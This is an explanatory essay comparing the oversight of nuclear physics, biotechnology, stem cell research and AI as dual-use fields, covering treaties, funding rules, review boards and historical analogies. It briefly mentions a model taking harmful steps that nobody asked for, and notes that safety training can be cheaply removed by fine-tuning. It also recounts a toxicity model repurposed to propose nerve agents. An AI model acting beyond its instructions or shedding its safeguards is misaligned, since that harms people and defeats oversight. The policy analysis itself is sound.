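# Governing dangerous AI research: what stem cell science, biotechnology and nuclear physics can teach

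## The four fields and how each is overseen

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physicists faced this problem on a large scale during the Second World War. Biologists faced it in the 1970s, when they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces from different organisms, and AI researchers have faced it in the past few years. Governments, universities and scientific societies have responded with treaties, funding rules, review committees, inspections and agreed limits. People now writing rules for AI often propose borrowing from these arrangements. They usually treat stem cell research as a model too, although its rules mostly address concerns other than dual use.

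### What "dual use" means

"Dual use" has two meanings, and writers switch between them. In export law and nuclear policy, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. For example, a centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can, with more time, enrich it for a bomb. In the life sciences, the phrase usually refers to research that promises large benefits and carries large risks, whoever uses it. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) takes this broader meaning from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. This meaning covers work that could reasonably produce knowledge or technology that someone could divert directly, or that could endanger public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

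Taken loosely, the term "dual use" covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes, yet nobody blames the manufacturer. They suggest reserving the label for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans argues instead that the label fits all research, and that lists of known pathogens concentrate attention where officials already expect trouble, while new threats are most likely to come from elsewhere. Evans is probably right about lists, but a label that fits every project doesn't help a committee with limited time. US policy from 2012 to 2026 used a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which covers life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious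 harm.

The standard example in nuclear physics is fission. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, led to both the atomic bomb and nuclear power.

In the best-known case in biotechnology, two groups of scientists published work in 2012 on H5N1 bird flu virus that they had altered to spread through the air between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a biological agent new or stronger properties. Knowing which mutations make the virus airborne helps people watch for them in wild flu, but someone with a laboratory and bad intentions could use the same information to make such a virus.

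Evans recounts an unusually clear example from AI. Researchers at a US drug company had built models to predict whether candidate medicines would be toxic, so that they could avoid the toxic ones. For a security conference, they had the system search for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be more potent than known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, and turning a list of structures into a weapon would take further work. But it took only a tiny change to turn a safety tool into one that finds poisons, and the researchers said the idea had never occurred to them before they were invited to the conference.

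Such an example is harder to construct for stem cells. *100 plus years of stem cell research* (Lendahl, 2022) describes how laboratories have used brain organoids, small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells, to study how the Zika virus affects the brain. A weapons programme could in principle use the same tissues to compare how badly different agents damage nerve cells, but the debate over stem cells in the past 25 years has been about other issues.

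### Who does the work and who oversees it

The parts of nuclear physics that matter for policy are fission, uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. People fear reactor accidents and states using civilian programmes as cover for building nuclear weapons. National laboratories do much of the research, public and private utilities run the power stations, and national regulators license the sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, provides international oversight. Article II of its Statute requires it to spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its own assistance serves no military purpose. It had 181 member states in December 2025 and about 2,500 employees, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Its best-known work is safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear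 material to weapons. States without nuclear weapons accept safeguards as a treaty obligation, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. In 2024 the IAEA applied them for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, at over 1,300 sites. Inspectors depend on states to give them access. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the agency's board, Iran has kept them out of everywhere except the Bushehr power plant. The agency could therefore reach no conclusion for 2025 about material that includes 440 kg of high-enriched uranium.

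Biotechnology alters living things, or parts of them, to make medicines, vaccines and crops. The most serious fear is that an engineered pathogen escapes, or someone releases it, and causes a pandemic. Universities, hospitals, companies and government laboratories do this work, in far more places than could enrich uranium. Biotechnology has no equivalent of the IAEA. As the law professor Alta Charo said at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), no single international institution has both the mandate and the capacity to oversee dual-use biotechnology. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons, but it has no formal procedure for verifying that states comply, and it covers research only indirectly.

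Oversight therefore falls largely to funders and to the institutions where scientists work. The most influential funder is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a group of federal research institutes. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) on a draft biosafety policy describes the agency as the "world's largest public funder of biomedical research". The NIH governs mainly by attaching conditions to its funding. One condition is institutional review, in which a committee at the university or company running a project must examine it.

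Stem cells can renew themselves and can also produce specialised cells such as neurons or blood cells. Embryonic stem cells can become any tissue in the body, and scientists obtain them by taking apart an embryo a few days old. Since the mid-2000s researchers have also been able to return ordinary adult cells to a similar state, making induced pluripotent stem cells. Universities and hospitals do most of the basic research, and companies develop treatments. Vertex, for example, has transplanted insulin-producing cells into a patient with type 1 diabetes. Critics object to destroying embryos. More recently they have also worried about animals that carry human cells and about embryo models, which are three-dimensional structures grown from stem cells that imitate part or all of an early embryo.

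The main source of common rules in stem cell science is the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional society. Its guidelines sort experiments by the review they need. The ISSCR cannot fine anyone or close a laboratory, so its influence depends on others adopting its rules. *When is stem cell-related research ethical?* (Sugarman, 2026) notes that many journals require authors to follow professional guidelines of this kind. Some national laws also address the same issues.

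For oversight purposes, AI research mostly means training general-purpose models on very large amounts of data. Policymakers call the most capable current models frontier AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis separate harms that a user intends, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with weapons, from unplanned harms that emerge in training. They report that by 2023 OpenAI was warning that AI systems could lower the barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons. A few private companies build the frontier models. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it, so many more people can adapt a model once its weights are public. No international agency inspects this work. The companies run most of the capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, and government institutes in a few countries also test some models.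 The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the US Congress has passed no comparable law.

### Accident, misuse and moral objection

Debates about dangerous research mix up three objections that call for different remedies: the research may cause an accident, someone may deliberately misuse the results, or the research may be wrong in itself, even without accident or misuse.

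Biologists use separate words for preventing accidents and preventing misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines biosafety as the practices and containment that reduce unintentional exposure or release, and biosecurity as protection against theft, misuse and intentional release. Sealed laboratories and protective suits serve biosafety but don't prevent the misuse of published methods. Nuclear specialists similarly distinguish preventing meltdowns from preventing diversion to weapons.

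Accidents and attacks are harder to tell apart in AI. A model may take a harmful step that neither its developer nor its user asked for. For them this is an accident, although to the victim it can look much like an attack. Locks and background checks on users would not prevent it.

Moral objections are different because better containment cannot resolve them. Sugarman, a bioethicist, uses the term "moral incursion" for research on morally sensitive material: human embryos, fetal tissue, embryonic stem cell lines and animals. On this view, the incursion remains even when the research is justified, so scientists should use alternatives if they can, and otherwise use as little of the material as possible for as short a time as possible.

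Stem cell governance grew mainly out of this kind of concern. Lendahl traces the ISSCR to the early 2000s, when the United States and other countries were arguing over how to regulate the creation and use of embryonic stem cell lines, and scientists had no international forum for discussing it. The first guidelines, in 2006, focused on embryonic stem cells. The field's best-known limit, the 14-day rule on growing human embryos in the laboratory, reflects concern for the embryo rather than a risk of infection or attack. In the United States, scientists still cannot use NIH funding to derive stem cells from embryos, though they may use it to work with the 503 existing lines that the NIH has approved (NIH, 2026).

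Recent disputes follow the same pattern. In January 2026 the NIH stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions (Seger, 2026, *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest*). The agency argued that other methods could drive discovery "while reducing ethical concerns" (quoted in Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*). A day later it paused the approval of new embryonic stem cell lines. Its stated reasons were practical: scientists were submitting fewer lines, and alternatives had improved. The ISSCR (2026) replied that embryonic cells are "essential and irreplaceable", and neither side was arguing about laboratory escapes or weapons.

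Stem cell research does carry physical dangers. Early gene therapies using blood stem cells gave some patients leukaemia, and the ISSCR has long warned the public about clinics that sell unproven treatments. But these are questions of patient safety, which medicine handles in its own way. Sugarman sets out seven criteria for ethical basic research with stem cells and mentions dual use once, in a list of possible applications of brain tissue models. Calling the whole field "dual use" therefore stretches the term. Others can learn from its rules how to set limits on research and review contested experiments, but very little about how to stop a determined adversary, because the rules were not written for that purpose.

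### How the fields differ

The table compares the four fields on the points that matter most to someone choosing a method of control.

| Field | Who pays | Physical material needed | Where the harm arises | Rules that bind private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Mainly governments; utilities for power stations | Uranium or plutonium, and large facilities | Mostly in use, as weapons; also in accidents at facilities | National licences for sites and materials; safeguards, through the state's agreement with the IAEA |
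| Biotechnology | Public funders, charities and companies | Living agents, genetic material and laboratory equipment | In the experiment (an escape), in publication (a recipe) and in use (an attack) | Laws on listed pathogens and on products; in the US, many research rules reach only recipients of federal money |
| Stem cell research | Public funders, charities and companies | Embryos, donated tissue or existing cell lines | In the experiment itself, for those who object to it; in use, when clinics sell unproven treatments | National laws on embryos and on medical products; patent licences; ISSCR guidelines only by adoption |
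| AI | Mainly companies and their investors | Compute: chips, and the data centres and power to run them | Mostly in use, after release or theft of the weights; possibly in training and testing | The EU's AI Act and a few US state laws; otherwise voluntary commitments |

The columns on money and on private companies belong together because American biologists have worked for fifty years under rules attached to grants. The draft NIH biosafety policy would greatly extend those rules by requiring an institution that takes any NIH money to apply the policy to all its covered research, whoever paid for the project. A November 2026 NIH notice, summarised on Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* page of regulatory changes, also attaches a condition to federal funding. By July 2027 recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that adhere to a federal screening policy. Neither requirement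 covers a company that takes no federal money. The 2026 policy on high-risk research likewise only "strongly encourages" such companies to follow it, and the US government concedes in a footnote that stopping the most dangerous work everywhere would take new legislation.

People have long argued about whether this gap matters. At the 2018 workshop, one participant complained that private firms have no duty to publish, so their research sometimes becomes visible only through patents. Others answered that many companies had adopted voluntary measures. Charo pointed to patent licences, a tool that people tend to forget. Owners of stem cell patents had been able to specify in every licence whether the buyer could use the technology for cloning, and such a term binds a company as firmly as any grant condition. In AI, the gap is nearly the whole problem, because frontier developers are funded by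 investment and sales, and a rule attached to research grants would miss most of what they do.

Publication also means something different in AI. Someone who reads a paper on an altered flu virus still has to make the virus, which takes skill, equipment and time. A company that posts a model's weights releases the working model itself. In one respect, though, AI is more like nuclear physics than biology, because training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, which are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and house.

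### A short timeline

- 1946: The General Assembly of the United Nations, in its first resolution, sets up a commission on atomic energy.
- 1953: President Eisenhower gives the "Atoms for Peace" speech, which leads to the founding of the IAEA in 1957.
- 1972: States open the Biological Weapons Convention for signature.
- 1975: Biologists meet at Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The NIH issues its first guidelines on the technique a year later.
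- 1998: Researchers report the first human embryonic stem cell lines.
- 2002: Leonard Zon and colleagues found the ISSCR, which publishes its first research guidelines in 2006 and new versions in 2008, 2016 and 2021.
- 2012: The US government adopts its first DURC policy.
- 2023: An open letter calls for a pause in training the largest AI models, and governments sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.
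- 2026: The US government replaces its DURC policies.

### The tasks of oversight

Charo describes governance as something spread along the life of a project, from the first idea through funding, experiment and publication to a finished product, with different people able to step in at each stage. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization observed at the same workshop that a journal editor is the last person who can catch a problem, and that a dangerous manuscript on the editor's desk means everyone earlier has missed it. An overseer of any of the four fields has to get the following done, roughly in this order:

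1. Foresee which lines of research could become dangerous.
2. Decide which projects need oversight and which to leave alone.
3. Pause a kind of research when nobody yet knows how to do it safely.
4. Set limits that no project may cross.
5. Review individual projects before they begin.
6. Decide what to publish and what to release.
7. Control the necessary materials, and inspect across borders.
8. Establish norms of conduct, collect reports of accidents and penalise those who break the rules.

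## Testing whether a comparison holds before borrowing from it

For nearly every one of these tasks, someone has proposed that AI copy a method from nuclear physics or biology. People usually argue about such proposals by listing how the two fields are alike and how they differ. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. According to the table, both pose catastrophic risks and both led to arms races, but only AI is general-purpose and only AI is becoming much cheaper. Counting the entries wouldn't settle much even if one list were longer, because most of them have no bearing on whether a particular measure would work. For example, one listed difference is that AI can resemble human intelligence, which may matter a great deal but doesn't affect whether an inspector can count chips.

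Examining one measure at a time is more useful than asking whether AI is "like the bomb" in general. This means working out which feature of the field made the measure succeed or fail, then checking whether AI has that feature. Nuclear inspections work, to the extent that they do, because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium and inspectors can weigh both. The question for AI is whether training a dangerous model also needs something scarce that outsiders can count. Failed measures are worth examining the same way, since AI may share whatever caused the failure.

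### The RAND study of four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, does something close to this. It scores nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four criteria. Vermeer chose these cases partly because influential people already wanted to copy their rules for AI, and partly because the four differ so much from one another.

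| Technology | Endangers safety or security | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Depends on physical things that someone can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer explains in a note that the "No" for genetic engineering under dual use describes biotechnology around 1975 and that threats have changed since. Such a score applies to a technology at a particular time, which is why this one looks odd after the bird flu experiments of 2012.

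Encryption is the most instructive of the four because controls on it failed, and Vermeer explains why. Until the 1970s only the US government had much use for encryption. Then publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for everyone else. The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to get the funding stopped, and then warned the organisers of a scientific symposium that their meeting would break arms-export rules. When neither worked, the agency tried talking to academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

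That agreement didn't last. Over the next two decades the government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on it. A National Academies report in 1996 concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and most of the restrictions were gone within a few years. They probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway, and those were likely the users the NSA worried about most. American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The weak "export-grade" option that engineers built into technical standards also left security holes, and researchers were still finding some of them in 2023.

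Vermeer concludes from this that governments should be wary of any control that depends mainly on stopping the distribution of software or model weights, and should avoid setting national security against the economy, because the controls then lose support. The US government took the opposite approach with the internet. It paid for the early work, left the design to engineers and handed the main network to private operators in 1995. This went well, but nobody at the start thought the internet could endanger lives, so it is a poor guide to a technology that might.

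The study recommends no single model. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, Vermeer would borrow from nuclear governance. If it poses little risk, something like the internet's self-government would be enough. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, the shared norms of genetic engineers are a better model than strict controls like those that failed for encryption.

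In 2026 a regulator faces two of Vermeer's scenarios at once. Training a frontier model fits the dangerous and expensive case. But Klyman and Piliero pointed out in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the frontier were free to download, and adapting one of those is cheap. A control designed for large training runs will do little about the downloaded models.

### What researchers do with the nuclear comparison

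*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history or theory. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works, then followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without properly examining a nuclear case, that made no recommendations, or that only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. These exclusions probably skew the sample in favour of the comparison, since someone who thinks it worthless is unlikely to write a detailed nuclear case study and base recommendations on it.

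The works cover four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry and security between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz finds the writers on domestic regulation fairly optimistic. Several of them look at nuclear power stations rather than bombs. Modern nuclear safety rules require an operator to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and a government could ask the same of an AI developer. Private utilities run many power stations and have to satisfy a regulator, so the usual objection that states ran nuclear technology while companies run AI is much weaker here.

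Hatz's main argument is that a comparison can supply useful concepts even when the fields are too different for one to serve as a template for the other. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power refrains from rushing to build superintelligent AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races and patent races, and found that investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

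A comparison can also show how a proposal might fail. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a similar AI proposal from whichever country is ahead could get a similar response. A comparison can also make ambitious options respectable. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and great powers seriously discussed the idea for a few years, so people can now propose an international monopoly over computing power without sounding absurd.

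Hatz is right about the ambitious options, which need hardly any likeness between the fields. The history only has to show that serious people once considered the idea. Concepts and warnings have to pass the same test as a template, though on fewer points. Learning from the failure of the Baruch Plan requires knowing why it failed, and the works Hatz reviews also attribute the failure to the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. If the Cold War was the main cause, the lesson about fairness is weaker. Deterrence assumes that each side can tell what the other is doing and can hit back, so someone would have to check both assumptions for AI before relying on the concept.

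### The case against borrowing

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the nuclear comparison is harmful as well as imprecise, because it inflates expectations about how far governments can control the spread of AI and uses up time that could go into more practical work. Combined with points from other critics, their case is strong.

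AI is a general-purpose technology, so restrictions on it affect medicine, banking and office work. The most important application of nuclear fission is a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so governments could bear the losses from restricting the whole field. AI also has no obvious threshold to police, because a somewhat better model is only somewhat more useful, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a country's position. Klyman and Piliero add that making bomb-grade material takes steps that a civilian power programme doesn't need, while the same AI system can help to make medicines or poisons.

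Companies lead AI research. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February. Participants noted that the US government had led nuclear weapons research itself and could build in safeguards as it went, but now has little direct influence over where AI research goes. The report puts current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, compared with under $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

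An AI model is software, which anyone can copy. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. In AI, chips come closest to this, but smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't recall them. Klyman and Piliero note that users can strip out the safety training easily and cheaply by training the model a little further.

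Finally, people disagree about what the danger of AI is. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what a nuclear weapon does, and later planners could describe in some detail a war fought with thousands of them. Vermeer finds that accounts of AI catastrophe lack that detail, and doubts that a vague danger can sustain an international agreement. These objections reinforce one another, because a government that wants to restrain a widely useful technology built by rich, competing companies needs unusually firm public support, and disagreement about the danger makes that support hard to get.

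Two of these contrasts depend on a simplified version of nuclear history, according to *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* by Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay. States negotiated that line over many years rather than deriving it from physics. Röhrlich also thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people involved believed they couldn't stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up.

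These are good replies to the claims about clear lines and a shared sense of danger. They don't answer the points about generality and copying, which seem to be the critics' best. But those points count mainly against measures that try to stop people from getting a technology. They are much less of a problem for measures such as accident reporting or a duty to show that something is safe before switching it on.

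The critics use comparisons too. Horowitz and Kahn recommend learning from the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, among others. Klyman and Piliero favour the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies agreed to limit dangerous manoeuvres and give notice of them. They suggest a similar duty to announce large training runs, and argue that the agreement has lasted because it restrains conduct rather than equipment. They are right to point to a specific feature, but they leave out another, which is that violations at sea are easier to detect. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice an unannounced training run than a captain would to see a rival's ship coming too close.

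### Choosing which part of the past to borrow

American officials have been especially fond of comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a similar programme to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy and that writers have paid too little attention to three parts of them: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

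Gibbons does find the nuclear comparison useful on command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier AI company can decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a released model comes later, through people who misuse it, but in both cases one person holds an alarming amount of responsibility. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of the US Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. Similar checks could plausibly work for AI, because a launch and a public release of weights are both hard to reverse, and a second person could refuse before either one happens.

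Other writers pick different episodes. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI with nuclear winter rather than nuclear war, and warns that focusing on the immediate effects of an attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude from eighty years of nuclear governance that countries should first govern AI at home, which they consider harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

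In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral regards the nuclear analogy as counter-productive and prefers the international effort to sequence human DNA as an example of steering a revolutionary technology towards public benefit. Governments and charities paid for most of that project, so they could set its terms, including the release of the data. They don't pay for frontier AI. The Genome Project is therefore a good guide to what a publicly funded AI programme might look like, but it offers little help with overseeing private companies that are already well ahead.

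Recombinant DNA is the favourite example of people who want AI researchers to govern themselves. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue that self-policing by experts is never enough. Biologists did voluntarily stop some experiments and draft safety rules, which the NIH adopted in 1976. Then the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, threatened to ban the research. A local review board held public meetings twice a week through that autumn and produced an ordinance that went beyond the federal rules, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Several other towns held their own debates. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so outside scrutiny evidently didn't drive the scientists away.

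Aidinoff and Kaiser's counter-example is the polygraph, or lie detector. American courts largely kept it out of trials, on scientific advice, but no comparable body oversaw its use elsewhere. In 1983 a congressional research office estimated that people outside the federal government were running more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring, despite weak evidence that the device worked. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following the same pattern. They conclude that oversight must include people from outside the research community and that reviews must be repeated, because scientists are poor at predicting what society will do with their inventions.

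Three histories are weak evidence for a claim that uses the word "never." In the Cambridge episode, outsiders improved the rules and won public trust, but that doesn't establish that the biologists' own rules would have failed without them.

### Few cases and no second run

Vermeer reads the same events differently, as a success for a small community of scientists who shared norms and agreed about the risk. Both readings fit the record, and we can't tell which is right because we don't know what would have happened in the 1970s without the town meetings. Hatz reports that scholars of the nuclear case acknowledge the same problem. Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they are reasoning from a single case whose record may be biased.

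Even the greatest apparent success of nuclear governance is hard to interpret. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have ever built or acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. It is unclear how much credit the treaties and inspections deserve, because Vermeer also reports that Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons even as it produced important parts of the system that now limits that spread.

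Biology offers something close to a second trial. From 2015, scientists called for a moratorium on making heritable changes to the DNA of human embryos. The subject was clearly linked to the earlier one, and many people had the earlier success in mind, but this time many leading scientists thought a moratorium unnecessary or unhelpful. Vermeer attributes the difference to more interested parties, bigger commercial interests and a dispute about ethics as well as technical safety. Two trials are very few, but they suggest that the number of people involved and the nature of the disagreement matter more than whether the field is biology.

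### A worked example: recombinant DNA in 1974 and frontier AI in 2026

The arguments above depend mostly on five features. The table scores the two fields on each one. These scores are judgements, and someone who sides with Aidinoff and Kaiser might give more weight to public pressure.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Frontier AI training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small group must comply, and its members share norms | Yes: a fairly small community of academic biologists | Partly: few companies can afford it, but they compete, and some are in rival countries |
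| One funder or authority has a hold over most of them | Mostly, in the US: the NIH could attach conditions to its grants | No: private investors and customers pay |
| The work needs a scarce physical input | No: living material and ordinary benchtop equipment, in city laboratories | Yes, for now: large numbers of advanced chips from very few makers |
| Specialists agree on a specific danger | Yes: for example, bacteria that acquire resistance to antibiotics or genes that cause cancer | No: the feared harms are varied, disputed and changing |
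| People can contain the result | Mostly: a sealed laboratory can hold a microbe | Only while the developer keeps the weights secure |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because each measure depends on particular features and the other features don't make it more likely to work. The voluntary pause of 1974 required a small group with shared norms and agreement about the danger. Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition and doesn't meet the second, so we should not expect a letter from researchers to stop the work, however eminent the signatories. Vermeer observes that developers promptly ignored the 2023 call for a pause, and that many of them had signed it.

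The NIH guidelines depended on a funder with leverage over the laboratories. No such funder exists for frontier AI, so a government that wants the same effect has to create that leverage by law, for instance through licences or liability. Reviewing experiments before they begin transfers better to AI, but the timing matters more than it did in biology, because a reviewer who finds a problem after a company has published a model's weights can do almost nothing about it.

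Frontier AI is easier to control through its physical inputs than recombinant DNA was. Nobody in 1974 could have governed gene splicing by restricting equipment, because any decent biology laboratory could obtain what it needed. People who take "an Asilomar for AI" to mean only that scientists agree to restrain themselves will overlook this advantage, which is the only one AI has in the comparison.

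The scores will also change. Vermeer thinks an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk could produce the missing agreement about danger. If developers learn to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, the advantage in physical inputs will disappear. The situation with recombinant DNA also changed once companies without NIH grants took up the technique.

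## Foreseeing danger before the research is done

The first task of oversight is to work out which research could become dangerous while there is still time to act. This is harder for AI researchers, who don't agree on what to fear or how soon, than it was for biologists in 1974, who could name the microbes they were afraid of making. Physicists and biologists have each described something dangerous years before anyone could have made it. AI developers mostly rely on tests and trend lines to foresee danger.

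### Szilárd and the chain reaction

In September 1933 newspapers reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, then the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London that year, read the report, looked for a way Rutherford could be wrong, and soon found one. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't push it away. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings the number of atoms involved would pass 10<sup>24</sup>, about as many as in half a kilogram of uranium.

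Szilárd didn't know which element would do this, so other physicists had decent grounds for ignoring his mechanism until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. Some still doubted it after that. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put it at about 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Niels Bohr objected that separating enough of the right kind of uranium would mean turning a whole country into a factory. He was wrong to think that no country would make such an effort, though he was roughly right about its size.

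Szilárd is now the standard example of a scientist who foresaw a disaster and made it less likely. Katja Grace examined that story in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilárd deserves his reputation as a forecaster. He predicted that a chain reaction would work, that a bomb based on it would be thousands of times stronger than any then in use, and that such weapons could matter in the war with Germany.

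His actions achieved much less. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction, a puzzling choice because a patent usually makes an idea more public. Grace asked a historian of nuclear secrecy about this in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, and the case study leaves Szilárd's purpose open. He may have wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. His later campaign for secrecy among physicists probably slowed the German bomb project, but that project was far behind for other reasons.

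Szilárd also persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* repeats the usual account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace found that the letter led Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but that the committee doesn't seem to be why American work later sped up. Hatz sums up Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best.

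Grace's version is more useful to an overseer because it separates whether a warning was right from whether it was effective. It also shows that a convincing warning that a technology would be terribly powerful gives governments a reason to want it. Szilárd and Einstein, for example, asked Roosevelt to speed up American research because they feared a German bomb.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that natural amino acids are left-handed and natural DNA is right-handed. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which are promising as medicines because they are more stable and provoke less of an immune response. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would be a whole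 living cell built from these opposite forms.

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Their argument rested on the same properties that make mirror molecules attractive as drugs. To raise a full defence against a microbe, the immune system has to cut up the microbe's proteins and display the pieces. The enzymes that do the cutting fit left-handed proteins, and a mirror bacterium's proteins would be right-handed, so it might multiply in a human body with little resistance. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't reproduce in it, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria would struggle to digest it. It could still feed, because some nutrients have no handedness. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants, and no one could remove it from the environment.

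The group thought a mirror cell was at least ten years away. They asked funders not to support attempts to build one, but also not to restrict research on mirror-image medicines. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, who gave the work up. This made it hard to dismiss the warning as coming from outsiders who disliked the field.

Dissent has come mainly from chemists who work with mirror molecules. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, thinks a living mirror cell is far out of reach and worries about restrictions on useful chemistry. Other sceptics doubt that a mirror microbe could find enough food to compete with ordinary ones. Researchers also disagree about where to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce,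 but it would also be one of the largest steps towards a mirror cell.

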